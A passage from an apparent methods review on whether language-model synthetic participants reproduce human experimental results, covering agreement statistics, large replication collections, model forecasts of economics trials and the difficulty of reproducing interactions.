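(τ_L − τ_H)² + SE_s² + SE_h²

where τ_L and τ_H are the true effects in the model and in people. If the human estimates have standard errors of 1.5 points, a perfect model with unlimited calls would still have an RMSE of about 1.5. Averaging over experiments with different outcome scales requires a common unit, usually Cohen's d, and then answers that are too alike inflate the error even when the effects in points are right.

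Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed a measure that combines correlation and size. It shows how closely the pairs follow the 45-degree line on which both readings are equal:

ρ_c = 2·Cov(h, s) / [Var(h) + Var(s) + (h̄ − s̄)²]

Cov is the covariance, the numerator of r divided by the number of effects, and Var is the squared standard deviation. For the doubled effects, **Lin's concordance coefficient** is 2 × 13.12 / (6.56 + 26.24 + 4.84) ≈ 0.70. The manual for VSNi's statistics program Genstat gives an equivalent form that separates the two components:

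ρ_c = r · C_b, where C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

The number v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the two means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. C_b is 1 when the means and spreads match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Since v and 1/v enter the formula in the same way, the coefficient is the same whether effects are twice as large or half as large.

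The next table compares the five human effects with several possible synthetic results.

| Synthetic effects | Signs matched | r | Slope | Mean bias | RMSE | Lin's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: 4, 8, −2, 12, 0 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Halved: 1, 2, −0.5, 3, 0 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 2 | −1.1 | 1.69 | 0.70 |
| Three points added: 5, 7, 2, 9, 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.59 |
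| Right sizes, wrong treatments: 6, 2, −1, 4, 0 | 4 of 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | 2.19 | 0.63 |
| All zero | 0 of 4 | – | – | −2.2 | 3.38 | 0 |

The doubled effects score no better than the zeros on RMSE, but far better on Lin's coefficient because they are in the right order. Which statistic is more useful depends on whether the researcher has human data to correct the scale.

Liu and colleagues use a weighted version of Lin's coefficient as their Effect Consistency Score. It equals 1 − MSE/V, where MSE is the squared RMSE and V is the squared error expected if the synthetic and human effects kept their means and spreads but were uncorrelated. A score of 0 means the synthetic effects are no closer to the human ones than uncorrelated effects would be. The team tested ten models with four kinds of prompt each, and the highest of the forty scores was 0.292.

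The best simulation by one score is often not the best by the other. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, had the highest PAS (0.589) when each persona included a life story, but the highest Effect Consistency Score when the prompt only told it to act as a human participant. With no persona, Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had one of the ten highest PAS values (0.514) but an Effect Consistency Score of 0.000. Rescaling the simulated effects would not have solved the problem even in the best case, because GPT-5 Nano overstated some effects and understated others.

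### Noise and the calibration slope

Sampling error in the synthetic estimates has a different effect on the calibration slope from sampling error in the human estimates. The slope uses the synthetic effects as the predictor, and noise in a predictor pulls a slope towards zero. The largest synthetic effects are partly large by luck, and the human effects do not share that luck, so the line through the points becomes flatter. In a large collection of effects,

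expected slope ≈ true slope × Var(τ_L) / [Var(τ_L) + SE_s²]

Suppose a model's true effects equal the human ones and have a variance of 6.56, as in the example, but each synthetic estimate has a standard error of 1.5. The expected slope is 6.56/(6.56 + 2.25) ≈ 0.74. A researcher would conclude that the model exaggerates effects, but the slope is below 1 only because the synthetic samples were too small.

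Noise in the human estimates moves the points up and down around the line, which widens the slope's confidence interval but leaves its expected value unchanged. Noise in the synthetic estimates does change the expected slope, but it is cheaper to reduce because synthetic answers cost less than human ones. With ten times as many independent synthetic answers per effect, the expected slope in this example would be 0.97. Reducing the human noise costs more, but a larger collection of experiments also narrows the interval.

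This reassurance has two limits. A prompt's wording also adds noise, and extra calls with the same prompt do not average it out. Errors in the human estimates do not bias the slope only if they are unrelated to the synthetic effects, which would not be true if the model had memorised the published estimates.

### Testing whether two effects differ

Researchers often compare a human and a synthetic result by noting that one is significant and the other is not. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) explains why this comparison fails. In a blog post on the same mistake, Gelman describes two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference of 15 has a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so it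 is about 1.1 standard errors from zero, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

The problem also affects results far from the significance threshold. Gelman's later post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which most researchers would read as no evidence and strong evidence. The estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the two experiments have the same design, the difference between the estimates is again only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

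The direct test divides the difference between the human and synthetic effects by its own standard error:

z = (s − h) / √(SE_s² + SE_h²)

A z beyond ±1.96 means that the effects differ significantly at the 5% level. Suppose every estimate in the doubled example has a standard error of 1.5. Each difference then has a standard error of 2.12.

| Human effect | Synthetic effect | Difference | p-value of the difference | 90% interval for the difference |
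|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (not significant) | 4 (significant) | 2 | 0.35 | −1.5 to 5.5 |
| 4 (significant) | 8 (significant) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| −1 (not significant) | −2 (not significant) | −1 | 0.64 | −4.5 to 2.5 |
| 6 (significant) | 12 (significant) | 6 | 0.005 | 2.5 to 9.5 |
| 0 (not significant) | 0 (not significant) | 0 | 1.00 | −3.5 to 3.5 |

The verdicts on significance differ only for the first treatment, although the data there are compatible with equal effects. They agree for the fourth treatment, although the effects there differ significantly. A joint test of all five differences adds up the squared z values and compares the sum, 12.7, with a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. It gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the differences are jointly significant even though only the fourth is significant when tested separately.

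The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent. They may not be in a design like the headline study, where each synthetic rating uses the same profile and headline as a human rating. The researcher can then combine both data sets in one regression and test the interaction between the treatment and the source of the answer (human or model), with random effects for matched participants and for headlines.

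A common shortcut is to check whether the human 95% interval contains the synthetic estimate. In the example, it does for three of the five effects. The second treatment fails the check because its human interval runs from 1.1 to 6.9 and the synthetic estimate is 8, but the difference is not significant in the direct test. The results can differ because the shortcut ignores the uncertainty of the synthetic estimate. When both standard errors are equal, a human 95% interval contains the estimate of a perfect model only 83% of the time. Wide human intervals, on the other hand, make the check too lenient. The interval for the first treatment, from −0.9 to 4.9, contains the correct effect, the doubled effect and zero.

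Checking whether the two intervals overlap is also unreliable. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) shows that when the 95% intervals of two independent means just touch, the p-value of the difference is about 0.01. The intervals can overlap by about half of one arm before p reaches 0.05.

A difference that is not significant does not show that two effects are equal, since a small enough human study will fail to distinguish almost any model from people. An **equivalence test** reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter for the decision at hand, and then tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

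(s − h + δ) / SE > 1.645 and (s − h − δ) / SE < −1.645

SE is the standard error of the difference. Both conditions hold exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ. With a margin of two points, none of the five treatments passes, not even the last, where the two estimates are identical. So for most of the treatments, the data establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

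Demonstrating close agreement takes a lot of human data. Even if the observed difference is zero, showing equivalence within one point requires a standard error of the difference below 0.61. Unlimited synthetic answers can remove the model's part of that error, but the human standard error would still have to fall from 1.5 to 0.61, which takes about six times as many people. Researchers should choose the margin before they see the data, based on the purpose of the study, because choosing it afterwards lets them make almost any model pass.

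### Wrong signs and exaggerated sizes

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) name two ways a significant result can mislead. A **Type S error** is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, and a **Type M error** is one that exaggerates the size of the effect. They measure Type M error by the exaggeration ratio, which is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

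Both errors depend on **power**, the probability that a study will produce a significant result given the true effect. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, power is 80%, significant estimates are too large by only 12% on average, and almost none have the wrong sign. If the true effect is one standard error from zero, power is 17%. An estimate must be almost two standard errors from zero to be significant, so even the smallest significant estimate is almost twice the true effect, and the average is about two and a half times the true effect. At 10% power, the exaggeration ratio is about 3.7, and about one significant result in twenty has the wrong sign.

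Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of eight percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this design would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference about eightfold on average.

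The interaction in the anger example has the same weakness. It was 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.42. If the true value is 0.4, a study with the same standard error will find a significant interaction only when its estimate is 0.82 points or more. A model that reproduced the true interaction exactly would then seem to understate the published estimate by half.

For synthetic data, the usual calculation of Type S and Type M errors is misleadingly reassuring. Very large synthetic samples bring the calculated error rates close to zero, but those rates concern the effect in the model, not the effect among people. Measuring these errors for people requires human results. The researcher counts the significant synthetic effects that have the opposite sign to the human effect, then compares the sizes of the rest with the human effects. In the doubled example, three synthetic effects are significant,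 none has the wrong sign, and the exaggeration ratio is 2.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these concepts have fewer uses than researchers recognise. It attributes the need for Type S errors to a poorly chosen null hypothesis, that the effect is exactly zero, and recommends testing instead whether the effect exceeds a minimum size that matters. The same reasoning applies to the gap between a model's results and people's, which is unlikely to be exactly zero. For the fourth treatment, the six-point gap is significantly larger than a two-point margin (p ≈ 0.03), which is more informative than showing that the gap is not zero.

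### Choosing a measure

Reporting sign agreement alongside its baseline, the calibration slope with its interval, and the RMSE beside that of a zero forecast would reveal most of the distortions in the examples above. A difference or equivalence test is more useful when a decision depends on one particular effect.

| Measure | Question answered | Distortion missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | Do the effects point the same way? | Any error in size |
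| Significance agreement | Do the tests give the same verdict? | Errors in size; opposite signs, unless counted separately |
| Probability Alignment Score | How probable is it that both support the same conclusion? | Errors in size when the evidence is strong |
| Pearson correlation | Do larger human effects go with larger synthetic ones, along a straight line? | Wrong scale; a constant added to every effect |
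| Rank correlation | Are the effects in the same order? | Every error in size that preserves the order |
| Corrected correlation | How strong would the correlation be without sampling error? | Wrong scale; a constant added to every effect |
| Ratio of effects | How many times too large or too small is an effect? | Opposite errors, once averaged |
| Mean bias | Are the effects too high or too low on average? | Errors that cancel |
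| Calibration slope | How much does the human effect change per synthetic point? | A constant error; scatter around the line |
| RMSE | How large is the typical gap? | Whether effects are too large or too small; whether the order is right |
| Lin's coefficient | How close are the pairs to exact equality? | Whether effects are too large or too small |
| Human interval contains synthetic estimate | Is the synthetic estimate compatible with the human data? | Large errors when the human study is small |
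| Difference test | Is there evidence that the two effects differ? | Large differences when the samples are small |
| Equivalence test | Is the difference smaller than a chosen margin? | Differences within the margin |
| Type S rate | How often does a significant effect have the wrong sign? | Errors in size; real effects that were not significant |
| Exaggeration ratio (Type M) | How much too large are significant effects on average? | Wrong signs; real effects that were not significant |

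## Main effects across large collections of experiments

The headline study tested a few models on one experiment. To measure how often synthetic participants reproduce human results, several teams have rerun dozens or hundreds of experiments. In two large collections, models reproduced about three quarters of the main effects. Their effects were usually larger than the human ones, and in one collection they also produced significant effects for most of the comparisons in which people had shown none.

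### Scenario experiments in psychology and management

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) reran 156 experiments on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. *Nature Computational Science* published the study in 2025, and the figures below come from the 2025 version.

All 156 were scenario experiments, in which participants read about a made-up situation and say how they would judge it or act. The team took them from the preceding ten years of five leading journals, including *Academy of Management Journal*. In *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, a profile of the project by the team's own university, team leader Ning Li explains that they chose this type because people can answer such questions without having lived through the situation, so a model might be able to as well. This selection favours language models, because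 the text contains nearly everything a participant needs. The results may not carry over to experiments with real money or physical tasks.

When a model misunderstood a scenario or gave identical answers on every run, the team added explanations to the original materials, along with constraints meant to simulate a more diverse population. Li compares this to highlighting a passage for human participants who skim. The team then repeated the original analysis as closely as it could, in the same software. If researchers change materials this way after seeing which results fail, they risk the translation hacking that Deck and colleagues warn against.

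In nearly 700 tests of main effects, the synthetic data led to the same conclusion as the original study 73% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. This rate was higher than for interactions. Agreement on direction, measured separately, was about 80% even where a result did not fully replicate, according to Tsinghua University. Many of the failures therefore seem to be effects that went in the right direction but failed another criterion.

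The sizes matched less well. Cui and colleagues compared them with Fisher's z, a transformation of the correlation r between treatment and outcome:

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The models' z values were about two to three times the human ones. For small effects, z is almost equal to r and to half of Cohen's d, so a human d of 0.4 corresponds to a z of about 0.2. A typical synthetic z would then be 0.4 to 0.6, or a d of about 0.8 to 1.3. Like d, z depends on the spread of the answers as well as on the shift between groups. Li suspects that repeated calls to one model produce both larger differences between groups and smaller differences within them. The shift in points may therefore be less exaggerated than the z values are.

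The most serious problem is that the models produced a significant effect in 68% to 83% of cases where the original study had found none. They reproduced significant human effects about as often, so a significant synthetic result is little evidence of whether people would show the effect. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 new effects, 60 of which would be significant in a human study. With rates in the middle of the two ranges, the simulation would produce about 46 significant results from those 60 and about 30 from the other 40. About 60% of these 76 results would also be significant among people, the same share as among all 100 effects.

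Cui and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, which is that model answers contain less noise, so their narrower confidence intervals might reveal small effects that the human samples were too small to detect. This must be true of some human null results. But to account for the whole figure, between two thirds and five sixths of the null results would have to be real effects that the human studies missed, and only larger human studies could confirm that. Even then, the models would have exaggerated the importance of those effects, since they generally inflate effect sizes.

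Replication rates were also significantly lower in experiments on socially sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics. According to Li, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers in these experiments even when instructed to ignore social norms. Li attributes this to developers' built-in safeguards.

### Preregistered survey experiments

Surprising and significant results are easier to publish, so experiments in leading journals are not representative of all experiments. A team led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar reduced this problem by building an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments, all with nationally representative samples of Americans. The archive, described in *Nature* in July 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, about 1,700 per experiment.

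The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents together with the experimental message and survey questions, then calculated each treatment effect by comparing the simulated responses across conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. In the team's 2024 working paper, the correlation was 0.85, and GPT-4 got the direction right for 90% of the contrasts that were significant among people. Both figures come from that earlier draft, not the *Nature* paper. Correlations were also high with prominent open-weight models and for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff.

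The 90% figure leaves out the human nulls, so it does not conflict with the false positives that Cui and colleagues found.

GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes here too. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* paper, says the predictions were too large by a factor of about two. That is roughly consistent with the working paper's suggestion to multiply each predicted effect by 0.56. Overestimating every effect by the same factor would not change the ranking of the treatments.

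Some uses need only the ranking. Ashokkumar's team used the archive to assess GPT-4 for pilot testing, choosing among interventions and spotting effects that need replication. The team also tested a harmful use, identifying the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone select the most effective ones from an existing set.

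A second archive contains 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many treatments at once. They provide 606 effects, or about 40 per study, compared with about seven per survey experiment. The correlations were lower in this archive.

### Human forecasters as a baseline

A high correlation may only mean that the results are easy to guess. Ashokkumar's team therefore compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the same effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled lay forecasts in the survey experiments, and its correlations were comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts in the megastudies. Experts also found the megastudy effects hard to predict, so GPT-4's lower correlations there do not only reflect a weakness of the model.

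Pooling makes this a demanding comparison. If each forecaster's predictions have a correlation of r with the results, and any two forecasters' predictions have a correlation of ρ with each other, the average of n equally variable forecasts has a correlation of

r_n = r · √[n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)]

If each forecaster's predictions have a correlation of r = 0.4 with the measured effects and ρ = 0.2 with every other forecaster's predictions, the average of 100 forecasters has a correlation of 0.88 with the measured effects. Individual mistakes mostly cancel, so a model that matches the pool is much better than the typical person in it. Averaging repeated calls to one model helps far less, because the calls tend to repeat the same mistakes. With ρ = 0.9, even an unlimited number of calls raises the correlation by only about 5%.

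The formula also suggests why combining model predictions with human forecasts might be more accurate than using either alone, as the *Nature* paper reports. Suppose the model's predictions correlate with the results at 0.85, the pooled human forecasts correlate with them at 0.80, and the two sets of forecasts correlate with each other at 0.75. If both sets have the same spread, their average correlates with the results at (0.85 + 0.80) / √(2 × 1.75) ≈ 0.88.

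Not every model reaches the human baseline. Lippert and colleagues found that GPT-4 slightly outperformed the pool of 119 researchers in the anger experiment from the first section, but forecasts from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had a correlation of only 0.07 with the observed effects.

### Marketing findings and field experiments

A replication of findings from the *Journal of Marketing* had almost the same success rate as Cui and colleagues' experiments. It covered 45 studies from 14 papers and used 19,447 AI personas, about 430 per study. The personas reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%). When interactions were included, they reproduced 68% of all 133 findings. The 95% interval for the main-effect rate is roughly 68% to 84% if the findings are treated as independent, but the true interval is wider because findings from the same paper are related.

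The researchers also varied the participants, media stimuli and measures to see whether the findings would generalise, and some results changed. This is one of the most attractive uses of a simulation, but without human data on the altered versions, nobody can tell whether people's responses would have changed in the same way.

Field experiments measure what people do in everyday life, for instance whether they take a job or donate money. Chen and colleagues, who reported the 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments mentioned in the first section, had Claude 3 Opus summarise each experiment's design and list its conclusions. For each conclusion, Claude wrote two false alternatives, one with the direction reversed and one stating that there was no relationship. A GPT model then read the design and chose among the three, without simulating any participants. In one case the options were that housing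 vouchers reduce employment, increase it, or are unrelated to it.

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Ruling out "no relationship" and guessing between the other two options would be right about half the time if nearly all the published conclusions report an effect. The 78% is well above both baselines, but it measures only direction. The team removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "Job training increases income by 30%" became "Job training increases income".

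Over repeated runs, the model was right nearly every time on 71% of the 1,261 conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so repeating the question would not reveal most of its errors. Its wrong forecasts often involved ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Cui and colleagues' simulations with synthetic participants did worst on similar topics.

Automation on this scale also needs human checking. Chen and colleagues compared the extracted conclusions with the original papers and discarded 377 conclusions, nearly a quarter of the total, because they were incomprehensible or did not appear in the papers.

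### Why collections can agree on direction and disagree on correlation

Synthetic effects can correlate at 0.85 with the human effects in one collection and at 0.5 in another, even if the models are equally accurate in both and get the direction right equally often. The next table shows two invented collections of five treatments, with effects measured in points on a 100-point scale. In each collection, the synthetic effects differ from the human ones by 3, −2, −2, −2 and 3 points.

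| Collection | Human effects | Synthetic effects | Signs matched | RMSE | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar treatments | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5, 1, 2, 3, 9 | 5 of 5 | 2.45 | 0.50 |
| Varied treatments | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 | 5, 3, 6, 9, 17 | 5 of 5 | 2.45 | 0.87 |

The correlation differs because it depends on how large the errors are relative to the spread of the human effects. If the errors e = s − h are unrelated to the human effects,

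r = SD(h) / √[SD(h)² + SD(e)²]

The selection of studies therefore influences the correlation. The treatments in a megastudy usually share a goal and an outcome, so their effects may differ little. An archive of 70 separate experiments mixes topics and questions, so a model that predicts which experiments produce large effects achieves a high correlation even if it cannot rank the treatments within any of them. Similarly, most of GPT-4's correlation in the anger study came from distinguishing between the six traits. A given amount of sampling error in the human estimates also hides more of the pattern when the true effects are close together.

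Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to use GPT-3.5 to rerun 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated known psychology studies with new participants. They could analyse only eight of the simulations, and these reproduced three of the eight original results (37.5%), half the rate in the larger collections. The older model or the choice of studies could explain the difference. Chance could too, because with only eight studies the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 76%.

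For some types of outcome, models can even understate effects instead of overstating them. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on the Upworthy Research Archive, which contains thousands of experiments that showed readers different versions of a news headline and recorded how many clicked. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, to predict a typical user's click-through rate for each version. On average, the predicted differences between headlines were only 39% as large as the actual ones.

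The simulated survey experiments overestimated effects, whereas the headline predictions underestimated them, so no single correction suits both. Halving the predictions would roughly fix the survey effects, which were about twice too large, but would leave the headline effects at only a fifth of the human effect. The tasks differ in more than the outcome, since GPT-4o mini predicted a rate for an average headline reader instead of answering as many different individuals.

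The choice of effect measure can also change the correlation. Suppose one treatment moves people by 4 points and another, in a different experiment, moves them by 8, with a standard deviation of 20 in both. The values of Cohen's d are 0.2 and 0.4. If a model reproduces both shifts exactly but its answers have standard deviations of 5 and 16, its values of d are 0.8 and 0.5, which puts the two effects in the wrong order. The Fisher z values that Cui and colleagues used have this weakness, which measuring effects in points avoids.

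Even the percentages for direction and replication do not all measure the same thing. Suppose a treatment has a significant positive effect among people and a positive but not significant effect among synthetic participants. This would count as a success toward the 90% in Ashokkumar's working paper. It would count as a failure in Zhu and colleagues' foreign-policy experiments, where they classify each effect as positive, negative or no signal and require an exact match. They also report agreement on sign alone, which they found in five of six comparisons when they simulated groups that discussed a decision or advised a leader.

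### Results with models from 2026

Both of the large simulation studies relied on GPT-4, which is now more than three years old. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* provides much newer measurements, but of direct forecasts rather than synthetic participants. The economist Eva Vivalt gave models the registrations and analysis plans of economic studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. To exclude results the models could have seen in training, Vivalt used only papers first released in 2026 and, for the newest models, only those released after the model's reported training cutoff.

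For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers. The next table compares the models on these effects. The errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, and each paper has equal weight.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every effect | 0.0400 | 0.200 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.173 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.153 |
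| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.153 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.146 |

Every model did better than the zero forecast, and GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 47% lower than that forecast's. Part of the remaining error is sampling error in the trials, which no forecaster could avoid. On the 538 effects for which Vivalt could subtract this sampling error, the reduction was 62%. Most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and the models that followed it, and the later models differ little.

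These forecasts also had nearly the right scale. The calibration slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5, so when a forecast was one point higher, the reported result was on average almost one point higher too. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098, which indicates that a minority of large misses accounts for much of the total error.

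For each effect, the models also gave a range meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time. About 80% of the ranges did, and they were wider for effects that were harder to predict. Confidence intervals from synthetic participants don't indicate how large the error is likely to be.

The test covers only effects that the registrations described well enough to forecast and the papers reported clearly enough to check. The procedure generated 14,103 questions from 39 papers, and 1,459 of them entered the main analysis. Forecasts were more accurate when study plans were longer, so a brief description of a new idea would probably produce less accurate ones. Vivalt also concludes that if a model can already forecast results this well, economics research that only slightly changes expectations may not be worth much.

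The frontier models used as baselines for Chiron, the specialised model from the first section, had average errors at least eight times as large as GPT-6 Astra's. The two tests used different experiments and tasks, so the gap cannot be attributed to the models alone. The Chiron baselines got the direction right for about four in five effects, barely above the replication rates of the GPT-4 generation. But the older tests were easier in at least one respect, because many of the published experiments could have been in the models' training data.

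## Interactions and differences between groups

A main effect averages over everyone in a study, but researchers often want to know for whom a treatment works. Von Hippel and Schuetze, in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, describe growing enthusiasm for this question across many disciplines, and note that some leading researchers call the focus on main effects "parochial". In the large replications, synthetic participants reproduced interactions less often than main effects, although they look well suited to studying group differences because a researcher can generate as many members of a small group as the analysis needs.

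If τ_A and τ_B are the treatment effects in groups A and B,

interaction = τ_B − τ_A = (B treated − B control) − (A treated − A control)

An interaction is a difference between differences. In the anger example from the first section, it is the difference between the woman's penalty and the man's.

The experimenters in that study chose whether participants saw a man or a woman, but nobody assigns participants to be Democrats or Republicans. An interaction with party therefore shows that the effect differs between the two groups, but not that party is the reason, since the groups also differ in age, religion and place of residence. The characteristic that defines the groups should also come before the treatment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a methods guide for experimenters, gives the example of a job-search programme whose effect seems to vary with participants'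 depression during the follow-up period. The programme may itself have changed who was depressed, which can bias the comparison. A persona prompt avoids this problem because its text is fixed in advance, unless the researcher groups synthetic participants by an answer they gave after the treatment.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

A treatment can have opposite effects in two groups, or it can work in the same direction in both but more strongly in one. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus explained why this distinction matters in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). A rating scale may put people in the right order without having equal steps, so that moving from 8 to 9 represents a larger change of mind than moving from 5 to 6. Adjusting the size of the steps while keeping their order may remove a difference in strength, but it cannot turn a rise into a fall, so opposite effects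 remain opposite.

Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 10% to 20% in one group and from 50% to 69% in another. In percentage points, the effect is almost twice as large in the second group. In odds (the number of supporters per opponent), support rises by a factor of about 2.25 in both groups, so there is no interaction on that scale. If support in the second group had risen to 60% instead, the effects would be equal in points but different in odds. Some differences in strength hold on every scale that keeps the order of the values. For example, if both groups start at 5 and one rises to 6 while the other rises to 8, the effect is larger in the second group on all such scales.

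When a model exaggerates effects, the ends of a scale can also create a false interaction. Suppose a treatment raises responses by one point in both groups on a scale from 0 to 10, from 5 to 6 in group A and from 8 to 9 in group B. A model that triples every effect would raise group A by three points, from 5 to 8, but group B by only two, because the scale ends at 10. The researcher would conclude that the treatment works less well in group B, although it works equally well in both.

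The same ceiling can hide or reverse a real interaction, as the next table shows. The interaction is the effect in B minus the effect in A.

| Human result | People, A | People, B | Human interaction | Model, A | Model, B | Synthetic interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effects | 5 → 6 | 8 → 9 | 0 | 5 → 8 | 8 → 10 | −1 |
| Larger effect in B | 5 → 6 | 7 → 8.5 | 0.5 | 5 → 8 | 7 → 10 | 0 |
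| Larger effect in B, higher start | 5 → 6 | 8 → 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 → 8 | 8 → 10 | −1 |

Dividing the synthetic effects by three would not fix the first case, because the resulting effects, 1 and 0.67, would still differ. The distortion begins before the average reaches 10, because some individuals reach 10 earlier. If every synthetic participant in a group answers 10, that group's answers have no spread, which makes the false interaction look more certain.

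Without a ceiling, a model that triples every effect would triple any existing interaction, but it would not create one where people show none.

### Why interactions need much larger samples

The human benchmark is weaker for interactions than for main effects. Take an experiment with N participants, divided equally between treatment and control and between two groups, with a standard deviation of σ in each of the four cells. The main effect compares two halves of the sample, while the interaction combines four quarters:

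SE(main effect) = √[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

SE(interaction) = √[4 · σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's. Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. If a message raises support by 3.75 points in one group and 6.25 in the other, the main effect is 5 points and the interaction is 2.5. The interaction is then half the size with twice the standard error, so it is only a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up this factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many people. If 500 people are enough to detect the main effect, detecting the interaction takes 8,000.

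With the original 500 participants, a study with 80% power for the main effect has about 11% power for this interaction. Statistically significant estimates of the interaction would be about three and a half times too large on average. A synthetic sample of the same size from a perfect model would also detect the interaction only about 11% of the time, and a critic might count the other 89% as failures of the model.

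Small groups make the problem worse. If group B makes up a share p of the sample,

SE(interaction) = 2σ / √[N · p(1 − p)]

If a group makes up 12% of participants, the standard error of the difference between its treatment effect and everyone else's is about three times that of the main effect. A researcher can correct the imbalance among synthetic participants by generating more members of the group, but this doesn't make the human benchmark more precise.

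In the anger example, such a benchmark would not detect that the model had assigned the larger penalty to the wrong group. One of the invented synthetic samples reversed the groups exactly, with an interaction of 0.4 instead of −0.4. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of √(0.42² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.59 and a p-value of 0.18. Even with unlimited synthetic answers, the p-value would be about 0.06.

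### How often models reproduce interactions

Cui and colleagues replicated 156 scenario experiments and found that synthetic data reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions, depending on the model, compared with 73% to 81% of main effects. They describe this as moderate to strong success.

Those percentages need a baseline, because the same models produced significant results for most of the effects that were absent among people. A model that produced a significant interaction three times out of four, in a random direction, would match 37.5% of the significant human interactions by chance. The actual rates are higher, but their margin over this baseline is much smaller than the raw percentages.

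*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), the replication of marketing findings described in the previous section, reports a lower rate. Its personas reproduced 27% of interactions, compared with 76% of main effects. The counts imply 6 of 22 interactions, which gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 48%, even if the findings are treated as independent. Cui and colleagues' lowest rate, 46%, falls inside that interval, so the two collections may differ less than the rates suggest.

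The reason for the low rate is disputed. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of language models in social research, attributes it partly to the models, versions of Claude 3.5, which it suggests may be limited in representing complex conditional relationships. The replication puts more weight on problems with the human evidence. Interactions also replicate poorly in replications with people, because they need more statistical power and depend more on context. Low power also makes them more vulnerable to publication bias, where journals favour significant results, and to questionable research practices. If some of the 22 published interactions were false or greatly exaggerated, a good model should have failed to reproduce them.

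The replication rates cannot separate these explanations, because calculating them assumes that each published conclusion is correct. Correlations corrected for sampling error come closer to separating them. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4's interactions with the human ones for three participant characteristics in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the 2024 working paper that preceded the *Nature* article.

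| Interaction of treatment with | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | near 0 | 0.17 |
| Party | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.55 |

For comparison, the raw correlation for treatment effects in the whole sample was 0.85. The corrected figures are more encouraging, especially for ethnicity, but they are based on very little signal. If the correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, as in the earlier formula, raising 0.16 to 0.55 implies that this product is about 0.08. If GPT-4's estimates contained no noise, more than 90% of the variation in the human interactions would be sampling error.

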